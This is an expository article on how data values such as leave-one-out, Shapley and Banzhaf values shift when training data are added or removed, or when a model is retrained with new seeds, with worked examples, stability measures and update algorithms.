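# How stable data values are when training data are added or removed

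## What a data value is and what it means for one to be stable

A data value is a number that measures how much one training example contributed to a machine-learning model's performance or to one of its predictions. Researchers use data values to find mislabelled examples, choose which data to keep, work out how much to pay data suppliers, and explain a model's behaviour. Data valuation is a branch of data attribution, which aims to trace a model's behaviour back to its training examples.

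The usual way of computing data values comes from cooperative game theory, which studies how to divide what a group has earned together. The training examples are the players, and the trained model's performance is what they earned. Ghorbani and Zou (2019) set out the approach in *What is your data worth?* with a medical example, in which a small neural network learns to predict heart disease from the medical histories of a thousand patients. The problem is how to compensate each patient.

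According to Ghorbani and Zou, an example's value depends on the learning algorithm, the performance measure, and the rest of the training data. The dependence on other data causes problems in practice because training sets change when patients withdraw consent, companies buy more records, or engineers delete duplicates. Once a company retrains its model after such a change, the existing values refer to a training set that it no longer uses. Stability is the extent to which those values still hold for the new training set.

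### Utility and the values built on it

Let D be the full training data and n the number of examples in it. The utility of a subset S of D, written U(S), is how well a model trained on S alone performs. *Data Banzhaf* (Wang and Jia, 2022) uses accuracy on held-out examples, the common choice for a classifier. For a single prediction, U(S) can be the model's confidence in the right answer, or 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

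The marginal contribution of an example i to a subset S that lacks it is the change in utility when i joins:

U(S ∪ {i}) − U(S)

Leave-one-out, Shapley and Banzhaf values are all averages of such changes. They differ only in which subsets count, and how heavily.

The leave-one-out value uses a single subset, all the other training data:

LOO(i) = U(D) − U(D∖{i})

It is positive if the model does worse without i and negative if the model does better.

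The Shapley value takes in every subset S that lacks i, and gives every subset size the same total weight:

Shapley(i) = (1/n) × Σ [U(S ∪ {i}) − U(S)] / C(n−1, |S|)

Here C(n−1, |S|) is the number of subsets of size |S|, so dividing by it averages within each size, and the factor 1/n averages across the n sizes. Lin, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of Shapley Value in Data Analytics*, also give an equivalent procedure that is easier to picture. It shuffles the examples, adds them to the training set one at a time, retrains the model after each addition, and credits each example with the resulting change in utility. The Shapley value of an example is its average credit over all possible orderings.

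The Banzhaf value drops the weighting by size and treats every subset alike:

Banzhaf(i) = (1/2^(n−1)) × Σ [U(S ∪ {i}) − U(S)]

Most subsets of a large set hold roughly half its members, so a Banzhaf value mostly reflects what an example adds to about half the data. A Shapley value gives as much total weight to subsets of three examples as to subsets of three hundred. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes these values and the leave-one-out value with one parameter, t, the probability that each of the other examples enters the subset. Setting t to 1 gives the leave-one-out value, setting it to one half gives the Banzhaf value, and drawing it at random between 0 and 1 gives the Shapley value.

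Shapley values have a property that game theorists call efficiency: they add up to the whole gain from training.

Σ Shapley(i) = U(D) − U(∅)

The values add up to U(D) − U(∅), where U(∅) is the utility with no training data, because the credits in any one ordering are successive steps from U(∅) to U(D), and averaging over orderings keeps the same total. Wang and Jia write the total as U(D) alone, and Lin and colleagues define U(∅) as zero, but U(∅) matters when utility is accuracy, since a model that has learned nothing still gets some answers right. In one of Ghorbani and Zou's tests, a logistic regression trained on 1,000 patients predicted breast cancer with 68.7% accuracy on 1,000 others. If blind guessing gets half the answers right, the values of the training patients must add up to 0.187, an average of 0.000187 each. Values this small are easy to reorder, since one extra correct answer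 among the held-out patients changes the accuracy by 0.001, more than five times the average value.

Ghorbani and Zou argued for the Shapley value using three fairness conditions. An example that never changes performance should get a value of zero, two examples that always contribute equally should get the same value, and values for separate performance scores should add up. Wang and Jia place leave-one-out and Banzhaf values among the semivalues, the family of methods that satisfy all three conditions, so Ghorbani and Zou's claim that leave-one-out values fail them is too strong. The Shapley value is the only semivalue that also satisfies efficiency.

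Retraining for every example takes a lot of computation, so many researchers use influence functions, which estimate the leave-one-out effect from the finished model. They do this by calculating how the model's parameters would shift if one example counted slightly less. The estimate is first-order, and its derivation assumes that training ran until the parameters settled. Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek point out in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) that this assumption is unrealistic in practice.

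### Two identical examples

Suppose a prediction depends only on two identical training examples, A and A'. The model gets it right if it has learned from either of them and wrong otherwise, so utility is 1 for any subset that contains A or A' and 0 for any other. The calculation can ignore the rest of the training data.

Leave-one-out is the quickest to compute. The utility is 1 with both examples and still 1 without A, because A' remains. The value of A is 1 − 1 = 0, and the value of A' is 0 for the same reason.

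The Shapley value averages each example's credit over the two possible orderings. If A is added first, it raises the utility from 0 to 1, so its credit is 1, and A' then adds nothing. If A' is added first, the credits are reversed. Each example therefore has a value of 1/2.

The Banzhaf value of A is its average contribution to the two subsets that don't contain it, the empty set and {A'}. A contributes 1 when added to the empty set and 0 when added to {A'}, so its value is again 1/2, and A' has the same value.

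If we delete A and retrain, A' is the only training point left. The only subset without A' is then the empty set, and adding A' to it makes a marginal contribution of 1, so all three methods give A' a value of 1.

The prediction and A' have not changed, but the leave-one-out value of A' has gone from 0 to the maximum, and its Shapley and Banzhaf values have doubled. The Shapley value had to double because efficiency requires the values to sum to the total utility, which is still one unit but now goes to one example instead of two. A data value therefore describes an example within a dataset, and even a correctly computed value can change a great deal after one deletion.

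The size of the jump depends on how many other examples are interchangeable with the one in question. *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* (Bai and Zhi, 2026) works out the general case for leave-one-out and Shapley values. With m interchangeable examples, each has a leave-one-out value of 0 when m is at least 2, and a Shapley value of 1/m of the group's value. The Banzhaf value follows from the same reasoning, since an example contributes only to subsets that contain none of the other m − 1, and these make up a fraction 1/2^(m−1) of all subsets.

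| Identical copies in the data | Leave-one-out value of each | Shapley value of each | Banzhaf value of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| 10 | 0 | 1/10 | 1/512 |

Going from ten copies to nine, the Shapley value of each survivor rises by about 11%. The Banzhaf value doubles, though from one tiny number to another, and the leave-one-out value does not move at all. (The row for three copies also shows the Banzhaf value breaking efficiency, since three quarters add up to less than 1.)

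This does not require exact duplicates. *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* (2026) demonstrates it with eight points in clusters of different sizes and a neural network that separates them by colour. Every point with a neighbour in its own cluster has a leave-one-out value of zero, because removing it does not move the boundary. The one point that forms a cluster by itself has a non-zero leave-one-out value and the highest Shapley value, and points in larger clusters have smaller Shapley values. Ordinary data are less tidy, and Bai and Zhi treat perfect interchangeability as an idealisation. When they grouped real images by similarity, they found that between 46% and 74% of the variance in what the model had to learn was constant within the groups.

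### Why a recomputed value differs

Suppose an auditor computes a value of 0.0004 for a training example in March. The company then deletes some records and retrains, and in June the same example has a value of 0.0001. The difference may have three sources.

One is a true change, in which the exact value is different in the new dataset, as it was for A'. Extra computing cannot remove it. *Dynamic Shapley Computation* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes this in terms of games, where adding a player creates a new game and the existing players' values can change. Not all of them have to. Yang and colleagues assume that each prediction depends on a small set of relevant training examples, such as the nearest neighbours of the case being predicted. Where that holds, adding a record outside the set leaves every existing value for that prediction unchanged. The assumption is an approximation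 even for nearest-neighbour models, because Shapley values also count subsets that lack all the close records, and in those subsets a distant record becomes the nearest one available.

Data values can also vary from run to run when the data stay the same. Most neural networks start from random parameters and process their training data in random order, so two runs on identical data give different models with different utilities. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) treats each run as one draw from a distribution of possible models. A difference in utility between two runs may have nothing to do with the data, and Wang and Jia found this noise large enough to make value rankings inconsistent from run to run. Redefining U(S) as the average performance over many runs on S would reduce the noise, but it takes many times the computation. Averages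 can also hide changes in the spread between runs. In a toy regression problem, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a training point whose removal shifted the average prediction only modestly but sharply widened that spread.

Estimation error arises because data values usually take too much computation to calculate exactly. Exact Shapley and Banzhaf values require the utility of all 2^n subsets, which means more than a million training runs for 20 examples. Ghorbani and Zou sample random orderings of the examples. They stop partway through each ordering, once the utility is close to U(D), and count the contributions of all later examples as zero. To isolate sampling error, Wang and Jia used ten synthetic points, few enough to compute exact Banzhaf values, and a logistic regression whose training involved no randomness. Any gap between their estimates and the exact values therefore came from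 the choice of subsets. They also state that if every estimate is within ε of the exact value, two examples whose exact values differ by more than 2ε stay in the right order. The breast cancer patients have an average value of 0.000187, so ε would have to be very small to guarantee their order.

Recomputing the values only once after a dataset change mixes all of these effects together. To separate them, an experimenter needs to measure, as a baseline, how much the values differ when they are recomputed on the same data with new random seeds. Differences within that baseline are not evidence that the dataset change affected the values.

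### Measures of stability

Researchers have compared old and new values in several ways, and the same set of values can look stable by one measure but not by another.

The crudest comparison uses the mean and variance of the values over all examples. It doesn't require matching individual examples, so it cannot detect when two examples swap values. If one example falls from 0.9 to 0.1 while another rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the mean and variance stay the same. The mean is even less informative for Shapley values, because the efficiency property fixes it at (U(D) − U(∅))/n, which depends only on the model's overall performance and the number of examples.

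The mean squared change per example is a stricter measure. It is the average squared difference between each example's values before and after the change, taken over the examples present both times. It depends on the scale of the values, which changes with the size of the dataset. *A Distributional Framework for Data Valuation* (Ghorbani, Kim and Zou, 2020) notes that individual Shapley values typically shrink in inverse proportion to the number of examples. Growing a dataset from 1,000 to 1,100 examples would then lower the typical value by about 9%, even if no example became less useful relative to the others.

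Rank correlation compares the ordering of values and ignores their scale, so it is the natural measure of rank stability. Spearman's coefficient is the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs that keep their order minus the share that swap. Both run from −1 for a complete reversal to 1 for an identical ordering. In *A case for data valuation transparency via DValCards*, Naggita and LaChance (2025) deleted entries from nine tabular datasets, filled the gaps by 12 different methods, and recomputed the data values each time. On a dataset about contraceptive choice, two of the methods led to Shapley rankings with a tau of 0.32, which means that about a third of all pairs swapped places even though both rankings covered the same examples. Some of that may be estimation error, since the Shapley values were estimated by sampling. Naggita and LaChance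 describe such rank changes as statistically significant, but the test they cite checks only whether two rankings are unrelated, not whether they differ.

Sign agreement measures sign stability as the share of examples that stay helpful or stay harmful. It doesn't measure the size of the values, and it is unreliable for examples with values near zero, because small changes can flip their sign.

To compare the measures, suppose the earlier example also includes a third data point, B, which independently contributes 0.7 to the utility. The Shapley values are 0.5 for A, 0.5 for A' and 0.7 for B. Deleting A raises the value of A' to 1 and leaves B at 0.7. The mean value rises from 0.57 to 0.85, and the mean squared change over the two remaining points is 0.125. Sign agreement is perfect, but the rank correlation between the remaining points' values before and after the deletion is −1, because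 B ranked above A' before and ranks below it after.

### What an auditor might want from values

The kind of stability that matters depends on how the data values will be used. Lin and colleagues sort the uses of Shapley values into pricing, selection, weighting and attribution. Four uses matter most to someone auditing a deployed model.

The auditor may want to explain one prediction, such as why the model refused a loan or repeated a false claim. This requires values computed for that prediction alone, because an example's value for a whole test set is the sum of its values for the individual cases, and the sum can stay the same while those values change in opposite directions. An explanation typically lists a few influential examples and whether each made the outcome more or less likely. The top of the ranking and the signs of the values must therefore stay the same when the values are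 re-estimated or the model is retrained on the same data. Stability under dataset changes matters less while the explanation concerns one fixed model, but it becomes pressing once the company replaces that model with a retrained version.

Ranking examples for removal requires rank stability, mostly at the bottom of the list, where the mislabelled and harmful examples should be. It also requires sign stability around zero, which is usually the cutoff between keeping and deleting. The absolute sizes of the values hardly matter. But each removal changes the dataset, so a ranking can go out of date while someone is acting on it. In the two-example case, A and A' both have leave-one-out values that make them look worthless, because deleting either one does no harm, but deleting both destroys the prediction. Bai and Zhi found the same problem when choosing which examples to keep. When ten examples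 had to represent ten groups, those with the highest Shapley values covered 6.0 groups on average, while a procedure that re-scored the candidates after each choice covered 9.7.

When data values are used to divide payment, their size matters most. If a patient's share is proportional to a data value, a change from 0.5 to 1 doubles the payment even if every rank and sign stays the same, so the mean squared change is the most relevant measure of stability. Efficiency is attractive here because it guarantees that the shares add up to the total, but it also lets people gain by copying data. *Towards Data Valuation via Asymmetric Data Shapley* (2024) describes a data packager who duplicates an entire dataset, adds no information, and collects half of the total value. Ghorbani, Kim and Zou imagine a seller who prices an example by its value in the seller's own dataset. The example may not be worth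 as much in the buyer's dataset, especially if the buyer has far less data. *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026), a paper on image generators, warns that attribution estimates need care when they are used to pay contributors or judge copyright claims.

Finally, an auditor may want to claim what the model would have done without certain data, for instance that it would not have produced an image if an artist's work had been left out. Tailor and colleagues give the natural definition of the effect of removing a subset, which is the change in the model's loss on the case at hand after retraining by the same procedure without that subset. For one example, this is a leave-one-out value, which can differ from the Shapley value. A has a Shapley value of 1/2, but the model would lose no performance without it. Adding up individual leave-one-out values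 can also badly misstate the effect of removing a group. For A and A', the sum is 0, but removing both lowers performance by 1. To support a claim about removal, the auditor needs a forecast that agrees with actual retraining, on average over several runs and for the whole group at once. Stable scores are not enough, because a score can come out the same every time and still be wrong about the effect of removing the data.

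## Retraining on the same data: how much values move when nothing has changed

In 2022 Wang and Jia tested how much values can differ between repeated runs on unchanged data. They took 2,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and mislabeled a random 10% of them. They then estimated the images' leave-one-out, Shapley and Banzhaf values five times, changing only the random seeds used in training.

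The model was a small image-recognition network from a programming tutorial, and utility was its accuracy on held-out images. For the Shapley and Banzhaf values, Wang and Jia sampled 50,000 subsets of the training images and trained the network on each subset five times with a different seed each time. This gave five sets of utilities for the same subsets, and so five sets of values that differ only because of run-to-run noise.

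The average rank correlation between runs was about 0.001 for leave-one-out values and 0.038 for Shapley values, but 0.856 for Banzhaf values. If each value is a fixed quantity plus independent noise, the correlation between two runs equals the share of the variation that comes from the fixed quantity. By this rough estimate, about 4% of the variation in the Shapley values came from the images and the rest from the seeds.

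Wang and Jia also plotted the values of 20 images, five of them mislabelled. For leave-one-out and Shapley values, a single image's values varied over the five runs by much more than the size of the values themselves, and the values of mislabelled and clean images overlapped heavily. For every k up to 50, fewer than 10% of the images in the top or bottom k% by either method stayed there in all five runs. If the five rankings were unrelated, about 6% of the images in the top half of one would also be in the top half of the other four. An auditor who listed the most helpful images would therefore get a largely different list from each run.

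### Why noise swamps small contributions

Suppose that training on all 2,000 images raises accuracy by 0.5, and that accuracy typically varies by 0.01 between runs on the same data. The average Shapley value is then 0.5/2,000, or 0.00025. Each marginal contribution is the difference between two noisy utilities, so its noise is √2 × 0.01, or about 0.014, which is 57 times the average value. Reducing the noise to the size of the average value would require averaging 3,200 such differences per image.

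Wang and Jia had far fewer. They estimated Shapley values by shuffling the images, and each shuffle uses 2,000 subsets, so 50,000 subsets amount to 25 shuffles. Each Shapley value therefore averages only about 25 marginal contributions, and in the illustration its noise is still 11 times the average value. Leave-one-out values do no better, because 50,000 training runs spread over 2,001 datasets also come to about 25 per dataset.

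Their Banzhaf estimator uses the same budget of 50,000 subsets much more efficiently, because every subset's utility counts towards the value of every image. For each image, it subtracts the average utility of the sampled subsets without the image from the average utility of those with it. Each average covers about 25,000 subsets, which reduces the noise in the illustration to about 0.00009. Wang and Jia prove that the Shapley value has no equivalent of this estimator. They also acknowledge that their results depend on the estimators as well as on the values, so much of the gap between 0.038 and 0.856 may come from how efficiently each method used its subsets.

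The figure of 0.856 also somewhat overstates how closely independent runs would agree. All five runs used the same subsets, so any error from that sample of subsets was the same each time and made the runs look more alike. An auditor who started from scratch would draw new subsets and should expect less agreement.

A repeatable ranking isn't always the most useful. In a separate test on 13 datasets, Wang and Jia mislabelled 10% of the examples, then flagged the 10% with the lowest values. Flagging at random would find about 10% of the errors. On CIFAR-10 images, Banzhaf values found 22% of them, Shapley values 15% and leave-one-out values 9%. But on a fraud dataset, Shapley values found 65% and Banzhaf values 47%. Banzhaf values came first on six of the 13 datasets.

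### The safety margin

Wang and Jia also worked out how much noise each kind of ranking can tolerate. They start with pairs of examples that differ clearly. Examples i and j are τ-distinguishable if, at every subset size, U(S ∪ {i}) exceeds U(S ∪ {j}) by at least τ on average over the subsets S that contain neither example.

Let Û be a noisy version of the utilities. Its distance from the true utilities U, ‖Û − U‖, is the square root of the summed squared errors over all 2^n subsets. The safety margin is the smallest distance that can reverse the order of some τ-distinguishable pair. It measures the worst case, in which an adversary chooses where to put the errors.

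| Value | Safety margin | With 10 examples | With 20 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | τ | τ | τ |
| Shapley | τ(n−1) / √(Σ 1/C(n−2, k)), for k = 0 to n−2 | 5.8τ | 13τ |
| Banzhaf | τ × 2^(n/2−1) | 16τ | 512τ |

(These are the published figures. All of them are too large by a factor of √2, since an error of τ/2 in each of two utilities is enough to close a gap of τ between them. The comparison is unaffected.)

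The proof rests on how each method weights the subsets. The difference between the values of i and j is a weighted sum of the gaps U(S ∪ {i}) − U(S ∪ {j}), and the cheapest way to reverse its sign is to concentrate the errors where the weights are largest. The leave-one-out value puts all its weight on a single gap, so corrupting two utilities is enough. The Banzhaf value weights all the gaps equally and so has no weak spot. If f(S) is the weight on the gap for S, the margin is

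τ × Σ f(S) / √(Σ f(S)²)

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most τ times the square root of the number of gaps. There are 2^(n−2) gaps, which gives the Banzhaf figure in the table. Equal weights reach this limit.

If each utility has a typical error of σ, the total distance ‖Û − U‖ is about σ × 2^(n/2), which grows as fast as the Banzhaf margin. The guarantee therefore holds only for pairs with τ greater than 2σ. With σ at 0.01, one image would have to beat the other by more than 0.02 at every subset size, and few pairs among 2,000 images are likely to differ by that much. Banzhaf rankings are more stable in practice than this guarantee implies, because the noise from random seeds is not adversarial and most of it averages out.

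The margin also does not protect against changes to the dataset. It applies to errors in the utilities of a fixed collection of subsets, but deleting an example removes half of those subsets and can change the exact values of the remaining examples, as it did with the two identical examples. A less noisy value does make such a change easier to detect.

### Values for one training run

One way to deal with run-to-run noise is to value the data for the run that produced the model, instead of averaging over possible runs. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method for this called In-Run Data Shapley. Neural networks learn in many small steps, each based on a small batch of examples. The method treats every step as a separate cooperative game, in which the players are the examples in the batch and the utility is how much the step reduces the loss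 on a chosen test case. An example's value is the sum of its Shapley values over all the steps.

Because each step is small, calculus gives an approximate answer without any retraining. Let w_t be the model's parameters at step t, η_t the step size and ∇ℓ the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. With the sign set so that helpful examples are positive, the value of example z is approximately

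Σ η_t ∇ℓ(w_t, z) · ∇ℓ(w_t, v)

where the sum covers the steps with z in the batch. An example gains value when learning from it pushes the parameters in a direction that also helps with v. A more precise version adds an interaction term, which lowers the value of an example that has many near-copies in its batch. In tests on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, the simple formula had a relative error below 10% and the more precise one below 4%. Computing the simple version took hardly longer than ordinary training.

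The calculation takes the starting parameters and the batches as given, so repeating it on the same run gives the same values. A second run with another seed defines a different series of games with different values, so an auditor can't infer from this repeatability how the values would change after retraining.

Wang and colleagues' values don't show what would happen if an example z were left out of training entirely. When the calculation leaves z out of step 500, it starts from parameters that the previous 499 steps produced with z still in the data. Wang and colleagues recommend retraining-based Shapley values for studying the learning process in general rather than one model. Their method also requires the test cases before training starts. They derived it for plain gradient descent, which they use to approximate Adam, a more popular training algorithm.

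Some evidence suggests that the signs carry over to a new run. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2 on about 10 billion tokens (word fragments) of text and found negative values for around 16% of the texts. When they removed those texts and retrained, the model reached the same test loss in about 25% fewer steps. This supports the negative values as a group, but it doesn't show that any individual text would keep its value or sign in the new run.

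### Values for the whole range of runs

Mlodozeniec and colleagues take the opposite approach and consider all possible runs. They compare the distribution of an outcome, such as the loss on one test case, when an example is in the training data with the distribution when it is not, and define the example's influence as the difference. That difference can be a shift in the mean, a change in the variance, or the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the outcomes would have to move to turn one distribution into the other.

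To show that the choice matters, they trained a network on the MNIST handwritten digits. They used influence functions to look for training examples whose removal would greatly change the variance of an outcome but barely change its mean. Retraining without those examples produced the predicted change. Someone auditing the data by average values would dismiss such examples as unimportant.

They also removed a random tenth of the training data and retrained 50 times, repeating this with 20 different tenths for each of two datasets. They ranked the removals by their effect on the mean and again by their effect on the variance. The top tenths of the two rankings overlapped by 8% on data on concrete strength and by 11% on MNIST, where unrelated rankings would overlap by 10%. Some of this mismatch may be noise, because a variance estimated from 50 runs has a standard error of about 20%. Of the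 attribution methods they compared, only unrolled differentiation, which follows an example's effect through every step of training, forecast changes in variance well.

The same work helps explain why leave-one-out values correlated so poorly in 2022. Using the concrete data, Mlodozeniec and colleagues compared the predicted effect of removing single examples with the actual effect. The correlation was close to zero in individual runs and approached 90% only when they averaged over hundreds of seeds, so the effects were real but too small to see in a handful of runs.

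Reusing the same seed doesn't solve the problem. With a fixed data order and batches of 32, deleting one example moves every later example up a place, so the first example of each later batch moves into the previous batch. Mlodozeniec and colleagues explain in an expanded version of their paper that small differences like these can lead to quite different parameters. They also tested whether averaging helps by removing the 5,000 CIFAR-10 images that influence functions rated most harmful. Accuracy improved more when they chose the images by average effect over ten seeds than when they chose them separately for each seed.

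### Repeatability in more recent work

Newer methods have produced much higher figures than the leave-one-out and Shapley results of 2022, but the figures are not always comparable. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026) examines models that learn to make predictions about tables by practising on many synthetic tasks. It ranks the training tasks by influence under different seeds and checkpoints (saved stages of training), and reports stability scores of 0.85 for influence functions, 0.80 for TracIn and 0.78 for TRAK. TracIn approximates the simple In-Run formula from a few checkpoints, and TRAK works with compressed gradients. The study ranks whole tasks rather than single images, and checkpoints from one run would tend to agree more than fresh runs do. It also notes that two methods can each be repeatable and still disagree about which tasks matter.

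*f-INE* (2025) treats influence as a hypothesis test so that the score accounts for the noise. The paper measures how much each example's score varies over three seeds, relative to the size of its average score. By that measure, f-INE's scores varied 64% less than those of LESS, an earlier influence method. Three seeds give only a rough estimate of variation, and the measure doesn't show whether the scores separate helpful examples from harmful ones.

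Results are less encouraging for reinforcement learning, where a language model trains on answers it generated itself. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026), three runs with identical settings all acquired the behaviour under study, but its strength was 1.0, 0.4 and 0.7. The paper tested two ways of tracing the behaviour to particular answers, one using the size of their gradients and the other using the direction. After a correction for the answers' fluency, size worked in the first run, direction in the second and both in the third. Confidence intervals calculated within a single run understated this uncertainty, so resampling the data from one run cannot replace training again.

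### Setting the baseline

A shift in data values after a dataset change is meaningful only if it is larger than the shift between repeated runs on unchanged data. Those repeated runs must include every source of randomness that the later comparison will include. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) distinguishes retraining noise from noise in the attribution method, such as its random sampling. An auditor who will draw new subsets after a deletion should therefore draw new ones for the baseline runs too. The paper also points out that all test cases evaluated on one trained model share that run's noise, so they are not independent checks.

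The auditor's example had a value of 0.0004 in March and 0.0001 in June, after a deletion. Suppose its value has a standard deviation of 0.0002 across repeated runs on either month's data. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of about 0.00028, so a drop of 0.0003 could easily be noise. If both figures are averages over ten runs, the standard error of the difference is about 0.00009, and the drop is more than three times that. This would be good evidence of a real change if the auditor had picked the example in advance. The condition matters because, among 2,000 examples, about 100 would pass a 5% significance test by chance even if no values had really changed.

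The rule also applies to whole rankings. If the rank correlation between runs on unchanged data is 0.856, a correlation of 0.84 after a deletion is weak evidence of a change, while 0.5 would be hard to attribute to noise. But a correlation close to the baseline doesn't prove that the values are stable. With the 2022 Shapley values, even a dataset change that completely scrambled the true ranking would have lowered the correlation only from 0.038 to about zero, a drop too small to notice in five runs.

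## Adding or deleting one or two examples: the dynamic Shapley experiments

In *Dynamic Shapley Value Computation*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2023) posed the problem of updating Shapley values when a single example is added or deleted, without computing them all again. They were thinking of data markets, where a broker trains models on other people's data and pays each person by Shapley value, and where people come and go. They wanted to save computing time, but their experiments also give some evidence of how far the values move.

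The example starts with a diagnostic model trained on the records of two heart patients. A third patient joins later. The utilities are illustrative numbers, not accuracies. Individually, patients 1, 2 and 3 give utilities of 5, 6 and 3. Patients 1 and 2 together give 12, patients 1 and 3 give 10, patients 2 and 3 give 13, and all three give 20.

With two patients there are two orderings. Patient 1 contributes 5 when first and 12 − 6 = 6 when second, so the value of patient 1 is 11/2. The value of patient 2 is 13/2. With three patients there are six orderings:

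| Ordering | Patient 1 | Patient 2 | Patient 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 5 | 7 | 8 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 7 | 10 | 3 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 7 | 10 | 3 |
| Average | 37/6 | 49/6 | 17/3 |

Patient 1's value rises by 2/3 and patient 2's by 5/3, although their records haven't changed. The third patient raises the total utility by 8 but gets a value of only 17/3, and the other 7/3 goes to the first two. Both earn more if the broker pays a fixed rate per unit of value, but if the broker divides a fixed sum, patient 1's share falls from 46% to 31%.

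### An identity for the change

Zhang and colleagues derive a formula for the change by algebra, but there is a shorter route through orderings. Take a random ordering of the n old examples, and let S be the set of examples ahead of example i. Now insert a newcomer x into one of the n + 1 possible slots at random. If x lands behind i, the marginal contribution of i stays the same. If x lands ahead of i, the contribution changes by

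I(S) = [U(S ∪ {x, i}) − U(S ∪ {x})] − [U(S ∪ {i}) − U(S)]

This is the interaction between i and x: how much more i contributes to S when x is already there. Of the n + 1 slots, |S| + 1 are ahead of i, so x lands ahead of i with probability (|S| + 1)/(n + 1). The probability that exactly the examples in S are ahead of i is the usual Shapley weight, 1/(n × C(n−1, |S|)). Multiplying the two and summing over every S that lacks i gives the change in the Shapley value of i:

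Δ(i) = Σ (|S| + 1)/(n + 1) × I(S) / (n × C(n−1, |S|))

For patient 1, n is 2, so there are two subsets S to consider. When S is empty, the interaction with patient 3 is (10 − 3) − (5 − 0) = 2, with weight 1/6. When S contains patient 2, the interaction is (20 − 13) − (12 − 6) = 1, with weight 1/3. The change is therefore 2 × 1/6 + 1 × 1/3 = 2/3, which matches the table.

The weights add up to 1/2 because x comes before i in half of all orderings. The change is half of a weighted average of the interactions, with more weight on large subsets, so it cannot exceed half of the largest interaction. If x mostly duplicates what i provides, the interactions are negative and i loses value, but i gains value if the two are more useful together. For the identical examples A and A', the only interaction is −1, which is why A' is worth 1/2 less when A is present.

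Deleting an example reverses the sign of the change. The same reasoning applies to Banzhaf and leave-one-out values. A Banzhaf value, like a Shapley value, changes by half of an average over many interactions, and for Banzhaf it is the plain average. A leave-one-out value changes by the whole of a single interaction, the one in the presence of all the other examples. For patient 1, the Shapley value changes by 0.67, the Banzhaf value by 0.75 and the leave-one-out value by 1.

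### Labels and distance

Zhang and colleagues added one point to each of two real datasets and plotted the change in every existing point's value. The datasets were Iris, which contains measurements of 150 flowers from three species, and Adult, a set of census records. In both plots, examples with the same label as the new point lost value and examples with other labels gained value. The changes were smaller for examples farther from the new point.

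The same-label losses follow from redundancy. The gains are less obvious, but a toy case accounts for them. Suppose two classes are equally common among the test cases. A model with no training data guesses and gets half the cases right. A model trained on only one class always predicts that class, so it also gets half right. A model trained on both gets every case right. If the training set has one example of each class, each example has a Shapley value of 1/4.

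If we add a second class-one example, the credit of 1/2 goes to the first example in the ordering whose class differs from those before it. The class-two example receives this credit unless it comes first, which means it does so in two-thirds of orderings and its value rises to 1/3. The two class-one examples split the remaining 1/6, so the original one falls from 1/4 to 1/12. The class-two example gains value because its class is now relatively scarcer.

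The three patients don't follow this pattern. Adding patient 3 raises patient 2's value more than patient 1's, even though patients 2 and 3 are both free of heart disease and patient 1 has a severe case. The identity allows either outcome, because the change in value depends on the interactions. Two plots, with one added point each, are also weak evidence for a general rule.

The largest drop in the Iris plot is about 0.006, which is not small. Accuracy cannot exceed 1, so the average value of one example among 100 is at most 0.01. If the plot used about 100 training flowers, as the later accuracy tests did, adding one flower lowered the value of the most similar flower by more than half the average value.

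### How to update the values

The obvious approach is to recompute the values from new random orderings of the changed dataset. Zhang and colleagues use this as their benchmark and propose several methods that require less computation.

The pivot algorithm exploits the fact that the newcomer leaves contributions ahead of it in an ordering unchanged:

1. While computing the original values, draw a random slot for a future newcomer in each ordering. Keep a separate running total of the contributions made by the examples ahead of that slot.
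2. When the newcomer arrives, put it in its slot and retrain only from there to the end of the ordering.
3. Add the new contributions to the stored ones and average.

For patient 1, the three orderings in which patient 3 comes later contribute 5 + 5 + 6 = 16, which the broker already has. The other three contribute 7 + 7 + 7 = 21 and require new training. The average over all six orderings is 37/6. On average, the method avoids computing half of the contributions. A variant draws new orderings for the half that requires training, so the stored half can come from a much larger sample computed in advance.

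When a second example is added, the algorithm keeps two thirds of the stored total, because an old example comes before the first new example in half of all orderings but before both in only a third. It then adds contributions from orderings in which the old example falls between the two new ones.

The delta algorithm directly estimates the change in each old example's value. It draws orderings of the old examples and, at each position, measures the utility with and without the new example, both before and after the next old example joins. These measurements give one interaction per position, which is how much the new example changes the old example's marginal contribution. The algorithm weights each interaction by the old example's position divided by n + 1, averages over the orderings, and adds the result to the old value. Interactions usually vary less than marginal contributions, and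 the number of orderings needed for a given accuracy grows with the square of the range. If the range is a third as wide, the algorithm needs a ninth as many orderings, though each requires up to twice as many training runs.

The same runs give the added example's value. The published pseudocode leaves out that example's contribution to an empty dataset, which would give the third patient a value of 7 instead of 17/3. When an example is added to 100 others, the missing term has a weight of only 1/101.

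For deletions there is a method that needs no new training, because every subset of the smaller dataset is also a subset of the larger one. The YN-NN algorithm (for "yes-no" and "no-no") stores two running totals for every pair of examples i and j and every subset size k. YN(k) is the total utility of the subsets of size k that contain i but not j, and NN(k) is the total for subsets that contain neither. If j leaves, the new value of i is

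1/(n−1) × Σ [YN(k) − NN(k−1)] / C(n−2, k−1), for k = 1 to n−1

Deleting patient 3 gives patient 1 a value of (5 − 0)/2 + (12 − 6)/2 = 11/2, as before. The drawback is that memory use grows with the cube of the number of examples. The arrays take up 15 megabytes for 100 examples and would take up about 16 terabytes for 10,000.

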